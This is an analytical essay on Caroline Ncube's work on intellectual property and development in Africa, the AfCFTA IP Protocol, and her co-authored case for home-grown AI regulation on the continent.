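# Caroline Ncube on African innovation policy and the governance of AI

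## Caroline Ncube's work and her view of what intellectual property is for

Caroline Ncube is a professor of law at the University of Cape Town. She studies how intellectual property (IP), the legal rights over creations of the mind, can serve development in African states. Since 2019 she has held the South African research chair in Intellectual Property, Innovation and Development. Her second term, at a higher tier of the national scheme, runs from 2024 to 2028, according to the chair's newsletter, SARChI Intellectual Property, Innovation and Development (2025). She also co-leads Open African Innovation Research (Open AIR), a research partnership through which, according to her university profile, she works on open development and access to knowledge.

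Ncube also advises the bodies that write the rules. Her website lists expert work for the African Union, for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency responsible for most IP treaties, and for the secretariat of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), which African Union members created by a 2018 agreement. She sits on the AfCFTA's advisory council on trade and industrial development and on an African Union taskforce on IP in joint research during disease outbreaks. In October 2025 she moderated a WIPO panel on how existing law applies to synthetic media. She therefore writes about continental policy partly as a participant. In *Science, Technology & Innovation and Intellectual Property*, Ncube (2021) says that her work on the AfCFTA with the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa informed many of the book's arguments.

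### Patents, copyright and the TRIPS agreement

An IP right gives its holder exclusive control over the commercial use of a creation, usually for a limited time. Patents cover inventions. An applicant must disclose how the invention works and show that it is new, usable in industry, and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. In return, the holder may stop others from making or selling it, normally for 20 years. Copyright covers the expression of ideas in works such as books, music, films and computer programs, but anyone may use the ideas themselves. The international minimum term for most works is the author's life plus 50 years.

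Limitations and exceptions are rules that let people use protected works or inventions for stated purposes without the owner's permission. Without them, a teacher who wanted to copy a substantial part of a book would have to identify the copyright holder, negotiate a licence and perhaps pay a royalty. If nobody could trace the holder, the teacher could not get permission. An exception for teaching removes the need for it. Patent law has a similar rule, the compulsory licence, which lets a government allow someone else to make a patented product, such as a medicine, without the patent holder's consent.

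The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, is the most important treaty here. It binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and sets minimum standards for nearly every kind of IP. Older IP treaties had weak enforcement, but TRIPS relies on the WTO's dispute system, so a state that falls short may face trade sanctions. Under its "three-step test", an exception to copyright must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the holder's legitimate interests.

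States keep a fair amount of freedom within those minimums, and Ncube sorts it into three kinds. The first comes from undefined words. TRIPS requires members to grant patents for inventions that are "new" and involve an "inventive step", but each country decides what those words mean, and can use that freedom to refuse patents on new uses of known drug compounds. The second is a choice of method, as with new plant varieties, which a state may protect by patents, by a special system of its own, or by both. The third is extra time for least developed countries, a United Nations category in which 33 of the 47 states listed in 2020 were African. These countries may postpone most TRIPS obligations for a renewable period. A separate exemption for pharmaceutical products lasts until 1 January 2033 or until a country leaves the category, whichever comes first.

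Ncube criticizes governments for often giving up this flexibility. She cites research showing that by 2012 more than twenty of Africa's poorer states, among them Malawi, Mozambique, Senegal and Zambia, allowed patents on medicines years before they had to. Angola, by contrast, wrote the exemption into its patent law. She calls the early adoption unfortunate because those states could have used the time to address their public health needs.

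Copyright shows the same pattern. Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria and Senegal protect many works for the author's life plus 70 years, twenty more than the treaties require. Morocco lengthened its term because of a trade agreement with the United States, and Senegal because of the IP law shared by the mostly French-speaking members of the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI). Ncube could not establish a motive for the other countries.

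Countries also need more than a clause in a statute to use this flexibility. TRIPS at first confined compulsory licences mainly to supplying the domestic market, which did little to help countries without drug factories. WTO members waived the restriction in 2003 and wrote the change into the treaty in 2017, so a manufacturer in one country can now export medicines made under such a licence to another country that lacks the capacity to make them. By October 2020, 26 African states had accepted the amendment. Ncube notes that the new route has its own difficulties and won't work without effective procedures.

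### Calibrating IP law to a country's goals

Throughout her work, Ncube argues that a state should calibrate its IP law to its own social and economic goals. Within the treaties that bind it, the state should decide what to protect, how much, and with which exceptions, based on what those choices do for the country. Legal theorists call this view instrumentalist because it values IP for its effects on people's lives. Ncube finds support for it in Article 7 of TRIPS, under which IP protection should promote innovation and the spread of technology in a way that serves social and economic welfare. From this she derives what she calls a public interest approach, which balances the interests of creators and users for the benefit of society.

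The goals come from national development plans and, for the continent, from Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan. The Union adopted it in 2015, though Ncube dates it to 2013, when member states committed themselves to its vision in an anniversary declaration. It has seven aspirations and twenty goals, including healthy citizens, a "skills revolution" built on science and technology, and economies that manufacture more of what they consume or export. The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) is one of its flagship projects. Ncube wanted the AfCFTA's IP Protocol, which the African Union Assembly adopted in February 2023, to be a model for national laws.

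Calibrating IP protection means not assuming that more is always better. Ncube reviews the dispute over whether strong IP rights produce economic growth and concludes that there is no incontrovertible evidence that they do. She points out that today's rich countries had little IP protection in the earlier stages of their development. She adds that the capacity to innovate in the poorest countries does not depend mainly on IP, since market size, infrastructure and effective government also matter. The historical point is suggestive, but it cannot settle present policy because those earlier economies grew under different trade rules and with different technologies. Doubt about strong protection also does not prove that weak protection brings growth. Given the evidence, though, the burden of proof falls on anyone who asks a poor country to protect IP more strongly than its treaties require.

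A 2008 South African statute, following a US model, requires publicly funded research institutions to protect and commercialise their results. Ncube, who studied the law's effects at two universities with Lucienne Abrahams and Titi Akinsanmi, reports the criticism that putting patents first may discourage scholars from publishing and sharing their work. She also objects to how governments measure innovation. The standard international statistics count systematic research inside institutions, so they miss much of the innovation in African economies, particularly in the informal sector, where businesses operate without formal registration. A government that relies on these statistics will tend to reward inventions suited to patents and overlook other kinds of innovation.

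Ncube does not oppose IP. In her 2021 book, which she wrote alone and released free to read, she argues for "openness", meaning how far people can access, help create and share a body of knowledge. Her core claim is that fully or partly open approaches to knowledge will "unlock significant value" and speed economic progress, including recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic. She also argues that most open projects depend on IP rights. For example, a programmer who releases software under an open licence, or an author who lets anyone copy a textbook, can set those terms only because the law makes them the owner. The exception is material in the public domain, which nobody owns.

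Ncube gives the example of teaching during the pandemic. When schools and universities closed, students lost access to printed library books and had to rely on electronic material. In poorer settings, she writes, open educational resources were the only electronic material students could reach. Well-funded universities also used these resources more than before, but still needed extra licensing concessions from publishers. She sees a lesson here for governments as much as for authors. Because open licences are voluntary, a state cannot rely on them to secure the right to education and has to write adequate exceptions into its copyright law.

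The example shows that closed libraries created a need that open material could partly meet. It does not measure how much students learned from that material, or what wider exceptions would cost African authors and publishers. The economic half of her core claim would need such figures to support it.

Ntando Sindane, a law lecturer at the University of the Free State, raised a different objection. Reviewing the book in *A Critical Discourse on the Relationship Between Science, Technology, Innovation, and Intellectual Property* (2022), Sindane praised its clarity but wanted a stronger critique of the colonial and capitalist foundations of the global IP system. Ncube does discuss the colonial history, writing that many African states inherited IP obligations that colonial powers had concluded largely for their own benefit. But she treats the resulting treaties as the framework governments must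 now work within, whereas Sindane objects to the framework itself. Calibration will seem too modest to readers who think the treaties are unjust, but it may be more useful than Sindane's position to a ministry that has to draft a patent bill next year.

### How the work reached AI

Ncube discusses AI only briefly in the 2021 book. While defining IP, she notes that the prevailing law protects works and inventions that people make, with or without technology, but not output that a machine generates with no human contribution. The passage draws on earlier joint work. In 2018 she and Desmond Oriakhogba, now at the University of the Western Cape, published an article on who owns the authorship of a photograph that a monkey takes of itself under Nigerian and South African law. The question of non-human authorship also arises with software. In 2020 she and Isaac Rutenberg of Strathmore University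 in Nairobi wrote a chapter on IP and the technologies of the "fourth industrial revolution", which include AI. Rutenberg and Tobias Schonwetter, a colleague of hers in Cape Town, were also among the ten writers of a chapter in *Open innovation in Africa* (De Beer, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020), to which Ncube contributed.

These four then edited a book together. Ncube, Oriakhogba and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*, set out to fill a gap: most legal writing on AI dealt with other continents, and the African work tended to take one topic or one country at a time. Their opening chapter puts four questions, here in paraphrase:

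1. What challenges and opportunities does AI bring to Africa, especially for law and policy?
2. Which features of the African context would lead to, or require, policies different from those elsewhere?
3. Do African legal and policy frameworks already exist that let the continent seize the opportunities and overcome the challenges?
4. If they do not, which legal and policy options would, and how can states develop them?

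The second question extends the idea of calibration from IP to AI. Asking which features call for distinct rules assumes that some do. In their closing chapter, the editors recommend regulation designed around African needs.

The editors list promising uses of AI in farming, medical diagnosis, energy, banking, climate adaptation and the protection of traditional knowledge. The risks they name are gender and racial bias, misinformation, arbitrary removal of online content, invasion of privacy, and wider inequality for women, children, older people and people with disabilities. In online commerce, a retailer can use AI to analyse its customers' behaviour and answer their questions through a chatbot, but the same system may mislead buyers and collect their data indiscriminately.

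Nagla Rizk, an economist at the American University in Cairo, explains in the book's foreword how inequality could enter such systems. More than 80 per cent of workers in Africa have informal jobs, and more than half the residents of African cities live in informal settlements. National databases largely omit them. A government that uses AI trained on those databases to plan relief or employment programmes may therefore leave out the people who most need help. Ncube had earlier made a similar complaint about gaps in innovation statistics.

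The figures in the opening chapter describe the period around 2022. Ncube and colleagues put global investment in AI at 91.9 billion US dollars for that year, and government and private investment in Africa's AI sector at about 17.5 million for 2019. The years differ, so an exact ratio isn't possible, but the gap is enormous. The forecasts are less trustworthy. They give 15.7 trillion dollars for 2030 as total investment in one place and as the size of the AI market in another, then suggest that Africa could capture a tenth of it. The systems they present as new, such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2, date from 2022 and early 2023, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

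Ncube alone wrote the 2021 book, an earlier one on IP cooperation in Africa (2016, with a second edition in 2023), and a 2025 article on food security and plant varieties. She wrote the opening and closing chapters of the AI book with Oriakhogba, Schonwetter and Rutenberg. Other scholars wrote the fourteen chapters between, and the publisher, LexisNexis, lists their names in the book's contents. For instance, Chijioke Okorie wrote the chapter on IP strategies for AI, and Angeline Wairegi and Melissa Omino wrote the one on using AI to preserve indigenous knowledge in Kenya.

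## Cooperation between African countries on intellectual property

Harmonisation means bringing the laws of several countries closer together. In African intellectual property (IP), the term covers three arrangements. Countries can share a filing office while each keeps its own patent law, which is mainly how the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO) works. They can adopt one law and run one office for all of them, as members of the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI) do. Or they can agree on common principles and leave each parliament to write them into national law, as under the IP Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). These arrangements give governments different amounts of room to adapt IP law to their own goals.

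### A shared office, a single law and common principles

English-speaking countries founded the African Regional Intellectual Property Organization (ARIPO) in 1976 and opened it to the rest of the continent in 1985. It had 21 members in May 2022, including Kenya, Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda and Mozambique. Ncube explains in *Intellectual Property Law in Africa* (2023) that ARIPO's members choose which of its treaties, called protocols, to join. To get a patent, an inventor sends ARIPO one application and lists the member states where they want protection. Each of those states may refuse the patent in its territory, so a successful application produces a bundle of national patents. Most of the protocols deal only with procedure, so the content of the law stays national. A protocol has legal force in a country only once that country has written it into its own law.

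In 2022, Ncube's *Intellectual property and the African continental free trade area* listed 17 members of OAPI, including Senegal, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali. They share one body of law, the Bangui Agreement, whose annexes set the rules for patents, trade marks, copyright and other rights. An inventor files one application without designating individual countries. If the common office grants the patent, it covers every member's territory.

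The African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* (2023), or IP Protocol, leaves the registration of rights with national and regional offices and does not itself create a system for granting patents. It takes effect 30 days after the twenty-second state deposits its ratification. Each party must then bring its own law into line with the protocol, and least developed countries have three years to do so. Each party must also notify the AfCFTA Secretariat of its IP laws, which the Secretariat circulates to the other parties for comment.

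### Patenting one invention in three countries

Suppose a Kenyan firm has built a handheld device that uses AI to diagnose crop diseases from photographs of leaves, and wants patents in Kenya, Senegal and Nigeria. Assume the invention is patentable in all three.

| Country | Where the firm applies | What a patent would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Kenya's national office, or ARIPO with Kenya designated | Kenya and, through ARIPO, any other designated member that does not decline |
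| Senegal | OAPI | All OAPI members |
| Nigeria | Nigeria's national office | Nigeria only |

Nigeria is only an observer at ARIPO, so applicants cannot designate it there, and it does not belong to OAPI. The firm therefore needs three applications under three sets of rules. The national office is enough for Kenya alone, and filing through ARIPO is useful only if the firm also wants patents in other member states, such as Ghana or Uganda. The OAPI patent covers Chad and Gabon even if the firm never plans to sell there.

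In *Opening the Floodgates to Untapped Markets* (2025), Mutua, a trainee advocate in Kenya, describes a Kenyan financial technology start-up that expands into French-speaking West Africa and has to maintain filings with both ARIPO and OAPI. Mutua argues that the duplicated costs and uneven enforcement deter investors. The example includes no cost figures, and it slightly overstates the problem, since a Kenyan company can protect its intellectual property at home without ARIPO. The company would still need a second application to expand, whichever office it used at home.

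The IP Protocol would not merge these applications either, but it would change what happens after the patents are granted. Nigeria would have to treat the Kenyan firm no less favourably than a Nigerian one. The Protocol also adopts regional exhaustion, which means that once a rights holder has sold a product anywhere in the AfCFTA market, it can no longer use the IP right to control the product's resale within that market. If a trader bought the firm's devices in Nairobi and shipped them to Dakar, the firm could not use its OAPI patent to stop the sale. Senegalese farmers might then pay less, and the firm would find it harder to charge different prices in Kenya and Senegal.

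### How far common rules should yield

Ncube accepts in her 2023 book that harmonisation is generally beneficial. It makes cross-border trade easier and could help African states act together to obtain medicines. She sees the method of harmonisation as the main difficulty.

A binding treaty gives traders the most certainty, but governments take years to agree on one and more years to apply it. Ncube cites an estimate that Uganda would have to amend 54 statutes to comply with the common market rules of the East African Community. She also describes how members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, agreed a protocol on trade marks in 1995, which only Paraguay and Uruguay have ratified, and one on industrial designs in 1998, which no member has ratified. She warns that where technology changes quickly, the law may be obsolete by the time the process ends. The European Union has done better,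 especially with trade marks, but its institutions have powers over member states that the African Union lacks.

Model laws, which states may copy in whole or in part, avoid some of these problems. A government can adapt the text to local conditions and still benefit from expert drafting. But countries adopt different parts, and a later treaty can override the model.

Ncube's strongest evidence for leaving states room to set their own rules comes from OAPI, whose shared law led its least developed members to adopt TRIPS standards while they could still postpone them. ARIPO's members kept the power to decide for themselves. Several of them also allowed patents on medicines earlier than they had to, but a country with its own patent law can correct such a mistake alone, whereas an OAPI member must persuade the others.

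She therefore recommends starting with practical cooperation, such as training examiners and making IP offices more efficient, and moving to common legal standards later. Those standards should still let each country adjust its law, because there is "no African 'one size fits all.'" However, every national variation is another rule the Kenyan firm has to learn before it can sell abroad. Ncube expects the right balance to differ by subject, with trade marks easier to harmonise than patents.

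She applies the same caution to the proposed Pan-African Intellectual Property Organization (PAIPO). African science ministers began planning it in 2006, and the African Union adopted its founding statute in January 2016. Early drafts would have made PAIPO a registration office, but the drafters removed that function after objections from ARIPO and OAPI, which the planners had not consulted at first. PAIPO's remaining tasks include harmonising IP standards and helping states with policy.

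Ncube agrees that African countries need common positions on IP but doubts that they need a new organisation to reach them. The African Group, through which they already negotiate at the World Trade Organization and WIPO, has won important concessions without one. She also criticises the new organisation's statute because it sets out no objectives, does not mention the flexibility in TRIPS on public health, and creates a board of appeal without saying who may sit on it or for how long. The statute needs 15 ratifications. By March 2023 six states had signed it and none had ratified it, so she advised governments to concentrate on the IP Protocol.

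### Ncube's proposals for the IP Protocol and the adopted text

In her 2022 paper, written while states were still negotiating the IP Protocol, Ncube set out what it should contain. She discloses in her book that she also served on the Protocol's research and drafting teams, so a match between her proposals and the final text is not independent support for them. But she stresses that state negotiators decided the wording, and they departed from her advice in several places.

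Her proposals on medicines were the most successful. She asked for regional exhaustion and for a commitment to accept the TRIPS amendment on exporting medicines made under compulsory licences. The African Union included both in the Protocol and gave parties three years from its entry into force to ratify the amendment. The Union also followed her in going well beyond earlier negotiating plans on traditional knowledge. Anyone who applies for an IP right based on such knowledge must disclose its source and prove both that the competent authorities consented and that the benefits will be shared fairly.

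The Protocol includes only some of the copyright provisions Ncube wanted. She wanted states to commit to the Marrakesh Treaty, which allows accessible copies of books for people who are blind or otherwise unable to read print. She also wanted copyright exceptions for education, works whose owners cannot be traced, and text and data mining, which is the copying and analysis of large collections by computer. The paper does not discuss AI, although developers use text and data mining to train AI models. Article 11 of the Protocol requires exceptions for education and research, including online teaching and research across borders, but it has no express exception for text and data mining or untraceable owners. On access for visually impaired people, states agree only to comply with their existing international obligations, so a country outside the Marrakesh Treaty does not have to join it.

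Ncube had also asked for a preamble that named the main international instruments on public health, but the adopted preamble refers only generally to the flexibilities in international IP law. According to Ncube, the negotiators feared they would have to reopen the text whenever a new instrument appeared.

The largest gap concerns women. In the 2022 paper, Ncube cites a common estimate that women make up 70 per cent of Africa's informal cross-border traders. IP offices record fewer women than men as inventors and patent owners. Women also have less access to land, education and finance, and the offices tend to be in city centres, far from many of their businesses. Ncube proposed awareness campaigns that reach women, help with the cost of registration, simpler procedures and services closer to where they work. She did not ask for IP rights reserved for women. She also expected women to benefit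 from good rules on plant varieties and traditional knowledge, because many of them work in farming and crafts.

The adopted text mentions women once, in Article 13 on utility models, which typically give short-term protection to smaller technical improvements. States "may, subject to their capabilities" offer technical assistance to small businesses, with special consideration for women, young people and people with disabilities. Article 26, by contrast, obliges states to strengthen organisations that represent farmers, traditional communities and small businesses with little capacity to enforce their rights. Many women could gain from that, but a state could fulfil the duty without checking whether they do. At the time, the AfCFTA states were also preparing a separate protocol on women and youth in trade, which may partly explain why the text mentions women only once.

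### Article 17 on emerging technologies

The IP Protocol does not mention AI. The relevant provision is Article 17, on "emerging technologies", a term it does not define. All four parts of the article begin with the words "State Parties may", so none requires a state to act. The examples below illustrate how a government could use each part.

- **Protecting emerging technologies**, through existing IP rights or a system designed for the purpose, in order to facilitate trade. A government could clarify how its patent law treats AI tools, or create a new right in collections of data.
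- **Promoting access to these technologies and their use.** It could widen research exceptions or pay for licences that public universities can share.
- **Supporting their use for industrialisation and value chains**, the linked stages of production from raw material to finished product. It could help food processors buy tools that grade crops.
- **Promoting environmentally friendly use.** It could favour energy-efficient computing when it buys AI services.

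A state could do most of this without Article 17, provided it respected its other treaties. Ncube calls the article "light touch" and finds that suitable, because governments are still debating, at WIPO and elsewhere, how IP law should treat AI and related technologies. A detailed rule written in 2022 would have come before most of the AI systems now in use, which supports her view. Critics can fairly reply that a government with few specialists will not act on an article that permits action but doesn't require it. The Protocol's health provisions show that the negotiators could have required more of states without dictating the content of their laws. Article 21 requires states to report every year on what they have done to promote local production of medicines, while Article 17 requires no reports.

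Protection and access can conflict. Suppose Kenya used the first permission to give companies an exclusive right over the data they collect. The crop-disease firm would control its photographs of infected leaves, and a Nairobi university that wanted to use them to train a tool for a neglected crop would need the firm's consent. The right would encourage the firm to collect more images but also let it stop others from using them. Kenya would not break Article 17, which permits it to promote access but does not require it to. If the article used "shall" instead of "may", the government would have to reconcile the two aims, perhaps with an exception for research.

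Other parts of the Protocol provide a weak check. Under Article 4, states "shall be guided" by a balance between public and private interests, and Article 35 forbids measures inconsistent with the Protocol's objectives, which include access to knowledge. But the objectives also include promoting innovation, so Kenya could defend the data right on that ground.

Intellectual property protection does not always reduce access, since patents disclose inventions and an open licence requires an owner to grant it. Protection conflicts with access when the law gives one party control over something others need and provides no exception.

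The two aims also have unequal legal support. Articles 11, 12 and 15 oblige states to protect copyright, grant patents "in all areas of technology", and protect trade secrets. An AI company can rely on all three. Those who want access can rely on the mandatory exceptions for education and research, but any measure designed specifically for AI is optional.

### Plant varieties as a test of the Protocol

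Plant breeding is an example of how the Protocol handles a subject on which African institutions already disagree. Although unrelated to AI, it raises a similar question about who may control something that others need for their work.

TRIPS lets each country choose how to protect new plant varieties. OAPI and ARIPO both adopted the model of the 1991 convention of the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV), which centres on the rights of commercial breeders. In 2000 the African Union proposed an alternative, a model law that also protects farmers and local communities. Ncube thinks the model law suits the continent better. UPOV and WIPO criticised it when it appeared. Some states adopted parts of it, but OAPI's members must follow the UPOV approach.

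According to Ncube, in early 2021 Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia, Tanzania and the OAPI states followed the 1991 version of the UPOV convention, while South Africa followed the 1978 version. She therefore recommended a regional system that could exist alongside UPOV membership.

Article 8 of the IP Protocol moves some way towards the model law. States must have a special system that covers farmers' rights, breeders' rights and the sharing of benefits, so they can no longer rely on patents alone. But the words "as appropriate" follow that list, and the article does not say whether a farmer may save, exchange or sell seed of a protected variety. An annex is to settle the details, and it "may draw from" African and international instruments that meet the states' priorities, which is wording both camps could accept. The inclusion of farmers' rights is a gain for Ncube's position, but the Protocol postpones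 the decision about seed, which matters most to farmers.

### Overlapping institutions, unwritten annexes and ratification

Mutua warns that the Protocol could add to a "spaghetti bowl" of overlapping IP rules. In 2022 Ncube expected no such overlap, because ARIPO, OAPI and the national offices would register rights while the AfCFTA's committee and secretariat coordinated policy. But the adopted text added an AfCFTA Intellectual Property Office, and Ncube writes in her 2023 book that nobody can judge the overlap until states define the office's role.

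Article 31 offers the best reply to Mutua because it obliges the new office to recognise and cooperate with existing ones. The African Union must still approve the office, and an annex will set its functions. But Article 23 also commits states to cooperate in "facilitating registration" of IP rights under the Protocol, so the office could still be given a role in registration. PAIPO's history suggests that ARIPO and OAPI would resist this. The Kenyan firm would benefit if the office passed one application to all three systems, but its costs could rise if the office issued a further right of its own.

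Much of the Protocol's content also depends on annexes that had not been written when states adopted it. Article 41 lists eight, covering plant varieties, geographical indications (names that link a product to its place of origin), trade marks, copyright, patents, utility models, industrial designs, and traditional knowledge with genetic resources. The office needs another annex, and one on emerging technologies is optional. Once adopted, the annexes form part of the Protocol, and states must comply with the additional obligations in them. A parliament that ratifies the Protocol before the annexes are ready therefore agrees to obligations it has not been able to review.

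Ncube defends the choice of a framework agreement on the grounds that a shorter text made it possible for more than 50 states with different legal traditions to agree. She adds that every annex should leave countries room to adapt the rules to their own circumstances. The need for agreement explains why the negotiators postponed the details, but a government deciding whether to ratify still cannot know how much room the annexes will leave it. Publishing drafts of the annexes before ratification would reduce that uncertainty.

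Member states were supposed to start negotiating the annexes as soon as they adopted the Protocol in February 2023. The published text still carries a notice that the Protocol has not fully come into force. The AfCFTA Agreement gives some reason for optimism, since 46 states had ratified it by March 2023, less than four years after it took effect, although they did so when the IP rules were still to come.

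## Why AI regulation in Africa should be home-grown

The IP Protocol leaves African governments largely free to decide how to treat AI. In the last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*, Ncube and colleagues advise them on how to use that freedom. Their advice covers AI law in general, including IP, health data and elections. They want regulation that is "home-grown and responsive to the peculiar needs of the African continent."

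They give three reasons. Existing African measures are piecemeal, local conditions differ from those that foreign rules assume, and regulation should advance Agenda 2063.

The word "piecemeal" comes from a 2023 article by Rachel Adams and colleagues, who describe governments stretching existing laws to cover the gaps that AI creates. Davis, who was studying privacy, similarly concluded that data protection law is the only domestic legislation that addresses AI in most African countries, and that it does not protect people well enough even against AI's privacy risks.

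Fragmentation alone, however, is a reason to pass a coherent law, which a government could do by copying the European Union's AI Act. The case for home-grown rules therefore depends on the other two premises, especially the one about local conditions. The book describes many of these conditions. Many African miners work on a small scale with basic tools. Communities pass on indigenous knowledge by word of mouth, often with no written record and no single owner. Informal work, which official data largely miss, makes up 92 per cent of women's employment in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Rizk's foreword.

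Some of these facts support the conclusion better than others. The co-authors mention that many households cook with firewood and light their homes with candles, which is a reason to extend the electricity grid but hardly one to write a different AI law. Informal work is a better example, because if official data omit most working women, a rule requiring companies to check their systems against those data will not protect them.

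### Evidence from Rwanda, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa

In 2020 Rwanda and the World Economic Forum set up a centre to develop rules for new technologies in line with the country's development priorities. The centre, the ministry responsible for technology and international partners then produced a National AI Policy, which Rwanda adopted in April 2023. The government wants to make the country Africa's leading innovation hub, and the policy contains six strategies:

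- train a workforce with AI skills;
- provide affordable and secure data storage and computing power;
- make more good data available for training AI models;
- build the state's capacity to regulate, in line with emerging global standards;
- invest in AI projects with social and economic benefits;
- put guidelines on ethical AI into practice.

Most of this concerns what Rwanda lacks, and only the ethical guidelines deal directly with how developers should behave. That focus is a sensible response to local needs. But Rwanda worked with foreign partners and chose to follow global standards, so it is not an example of a country acting independently.

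Egypt adopted a national AI strategy in 2021. The strategy, prepared by the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, has four pillars: AI in government, AI for development, building skills, and international activities. The government wants Egypt to lead regional cooperation among African and Arab states. In April 2023 the communications ministry published the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI. The charter draws on principles from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its values are human-centredness, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and security and safety.

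The charter is meant to tell citizens what to expect of AI systems, and to tell foreign developers what Egypt needs before they sell there. The government also hopes it will show investors, and the organisations that rank countries on AI, that Egypt follows responsible practice. The charter is a set of guidelines, which the government plans to review every year.

Nigeria and South Africa had done less by the end of 2023. Nigeria opened a national centre for AI and robotics in 2020 and had been planning an AI policy since 2022. South Africa had funded a network of university AI researchers since 2011, and a presidential commission reported on the "fourth industrial revolution" in 2020. The book's second chapter criticises that commission for treating gender as binary and failing to address race, so a policy written at home can still overlook much of the population.

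All this evidence concerns plans and institutions. Ncube and colleagues report no case in which a regulator used one of these documents to stop a harmful system or help a useful one. They also write that Article 17 of the IP Protocol obliges states to act on emerging technologies, but it only permits them to do so.

### Five approaches and five priorities

For the content of the rules, the co-authors draw on a September 2023 study by the consultancy EY, which compared the United States, the European Union, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan and China. The table applies the study's five approaches to an imaginary lender that uses AI to approve small loans.

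| Approach | How it works | What it could mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Rules follow OECD principles such as human rights, transparency and risk management | It must be able to explain why it refused a loan |
| Risk-based rules | Duties depend on the risk to values such as privacy and non-discrimination | Its loan decisions face stricter checks than its customer-service chatbot |
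| Regulatory sandboxes | Companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision | It tries the system on a few hundred borrowers first |
| Sector rules | Each field has its own rules | The financial regulator writes the rules for lenders |
| General rules | One framework covers all fields as part of wider digital policy | Lenders, hospitals and mines all follow the same AI law |

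Countries can combine these approaches. A country could, for example, write risk-based rules for banking alone, because principles, risk levels and sandboxes concern the content of the rules, and the choice between sector and general rules concerns their scope. Ncube and colleagues warn that sandboxes may put commercial interests first and weaken consumer protection. They also add a tool missing from EY's study, the executive order, which President Biden used for AI in October 2023.

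EY's study is a catalogue of what governments elsewhere have tried. None of the eight jurisdictions is African, and the co-authors cite no results that would tell a ministry in Lusaka which approach works. They leave the choice between sector and general rules to African lawmakers. If a country opts for general rules, they want those rules to address five priorities, here in paraphrase:

1. Reduce bias in AI, including bias over gender, ethnicity and race.
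2. Protect personal data, especially sensitive data on health, finance and indigenous knowledge.
3. Put people and human rights at the centre of AI development and of the law.
4. Balance the protection of AI technology against access and use, with more weight on access and use.
5. Have investors and regulators take an approach that favours development and the public interest.

A European legislator could accept the first three priorities with few changes, although a European list would probably not put indigenous knowledge beside medical records. The fourth is more distinctive because it establishes which aim a government should favour when two conflict. The co-authors justify it by Africa's need for the datasets that AI depends on, and it leads to their recommendation on IP. The fifth is harder to put into law. A state can instruct its own regulators, but investors will favour development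 only if the rules or the profits give them a reason to.

The priorities can also conflict. A hospital that shares scans with the developer of a diagnostic tool helps with access but puts privacy at risk. On health, the co-authors say that protecting human rights from abuse must come before the fear that strict rules will hold back innovation. They offer no similar ranking for farming or credit.

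### Adapting foreign principles and copying them

"Home-grown" regulation can still have foreign influences. Ncube and colleagues count Egypt's charter among Africa's own initiatives, and they call the OECD principles a useful measure for labour law. On energy, mining and farming, though, they endorse other contributors' stricter recommendation that governments should tailor their own rules "rather than adopting European or other models." They do not explain how to tell a tailored rule from an adopted one.

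Egypt's charter is hard to classify as home-grown because all five of its values also appear in the OECD's principles, which makes it a copy if judged by its values alone. A better test of whether regulation is home-grown is whether local facts change what somebody has to do to comply.

Suppose a government in sub-Saharan Africa applies the OECD's principle of fairness to the imaginary lender. If it tells the lender to check for bias using payroll records, the check will miss nearly all working women, because their jobs are informal. The government could instead tell the lender to test the system on market traders and others without payslips. That rule would be home-grown in a useful sense because it fits the country, even though the principle came from the OECD.

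By this test, the evidence on Egypt is incomplete. The government can adapt the charter at each annual review, and its aim of telling foreign developers what the country needs gives it a reason to do so. But it also wants to impress investors and ranking bodies, and a familiar list of values will reassure them most. The co-authors report that Egypt fitted the principles to its local context, but they give no example of a guideline that changed as a result.

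They also set the condition that states develop the rules through an open, consultative and transparent process. Consultation matters because officials in a capital may not know how a market trader borrows money. A well-adapted rule drafted in secret would not fully meet their standard.

### Two objections

Different national rules on AI would raise costs for companies that sell across borders, as different IP rules already do. The AI book's chapter on data recommends harmonising national rules with regional AI strategies, and its chapter on agriculture recommends that the African Union coordinate its members. "Home-grown" could therefore mean either national rules or rules for the whole continent.

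The co-authors mention both national and regional initiatives but do not say which should do what. Countries could agree common rules where conditions are similar, as with informal employment, and decide the rest themselves. Copying the European Union's rules would not necessarily be cheaper. A Lagos start-up that sells only in West Africa gains little if Nigeria matches EU rules unless neighbouring countries do too. But nobody in this debate has put a figure on the cost of divergence.

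The second objection is that the chapter gives regulators too few criteria for choosing an approach. A ministry that reads it will learn that five approaches exist and that whichever it picks should be flexible, balanced and suited to African life. A government could describe almost any AI law that way, and could also say that it serves Agenda 2063. The co-authors can reply that they were writing for more than fifty countries with different institutions, and that a single answer would contradict their argument. That excuses them from recommending one approach, but they could still have listed the facts on which the choice depends. A country with a strong financial regulator and a capable health authority can probably manage sector rules. Where those bodies barely exist, a single AI office may be more realistic. The co-authors recognise that lawmakers need more training in how AI affects each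 field, which makes the lack of criteria more serious.

### The African Union's strategy and national strategies

In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked the African Union to develop a regional regulatory framework that would make AI serve the needs of Africans. The Union's Executive Council endorsed a non-binding Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, seven months after the book's preface. The Union asks its members to review and perhaps amend their laws, and wants AI systems to respect the rights, culture and values of Africans. It also recommends harmonising IP laws at regional level so that African companies can reach larger markets. The Union's official policy now uses the co-authors' language, although that does not prove they influenced it. The Union also calls for common rules, a subject their chapter left vague.

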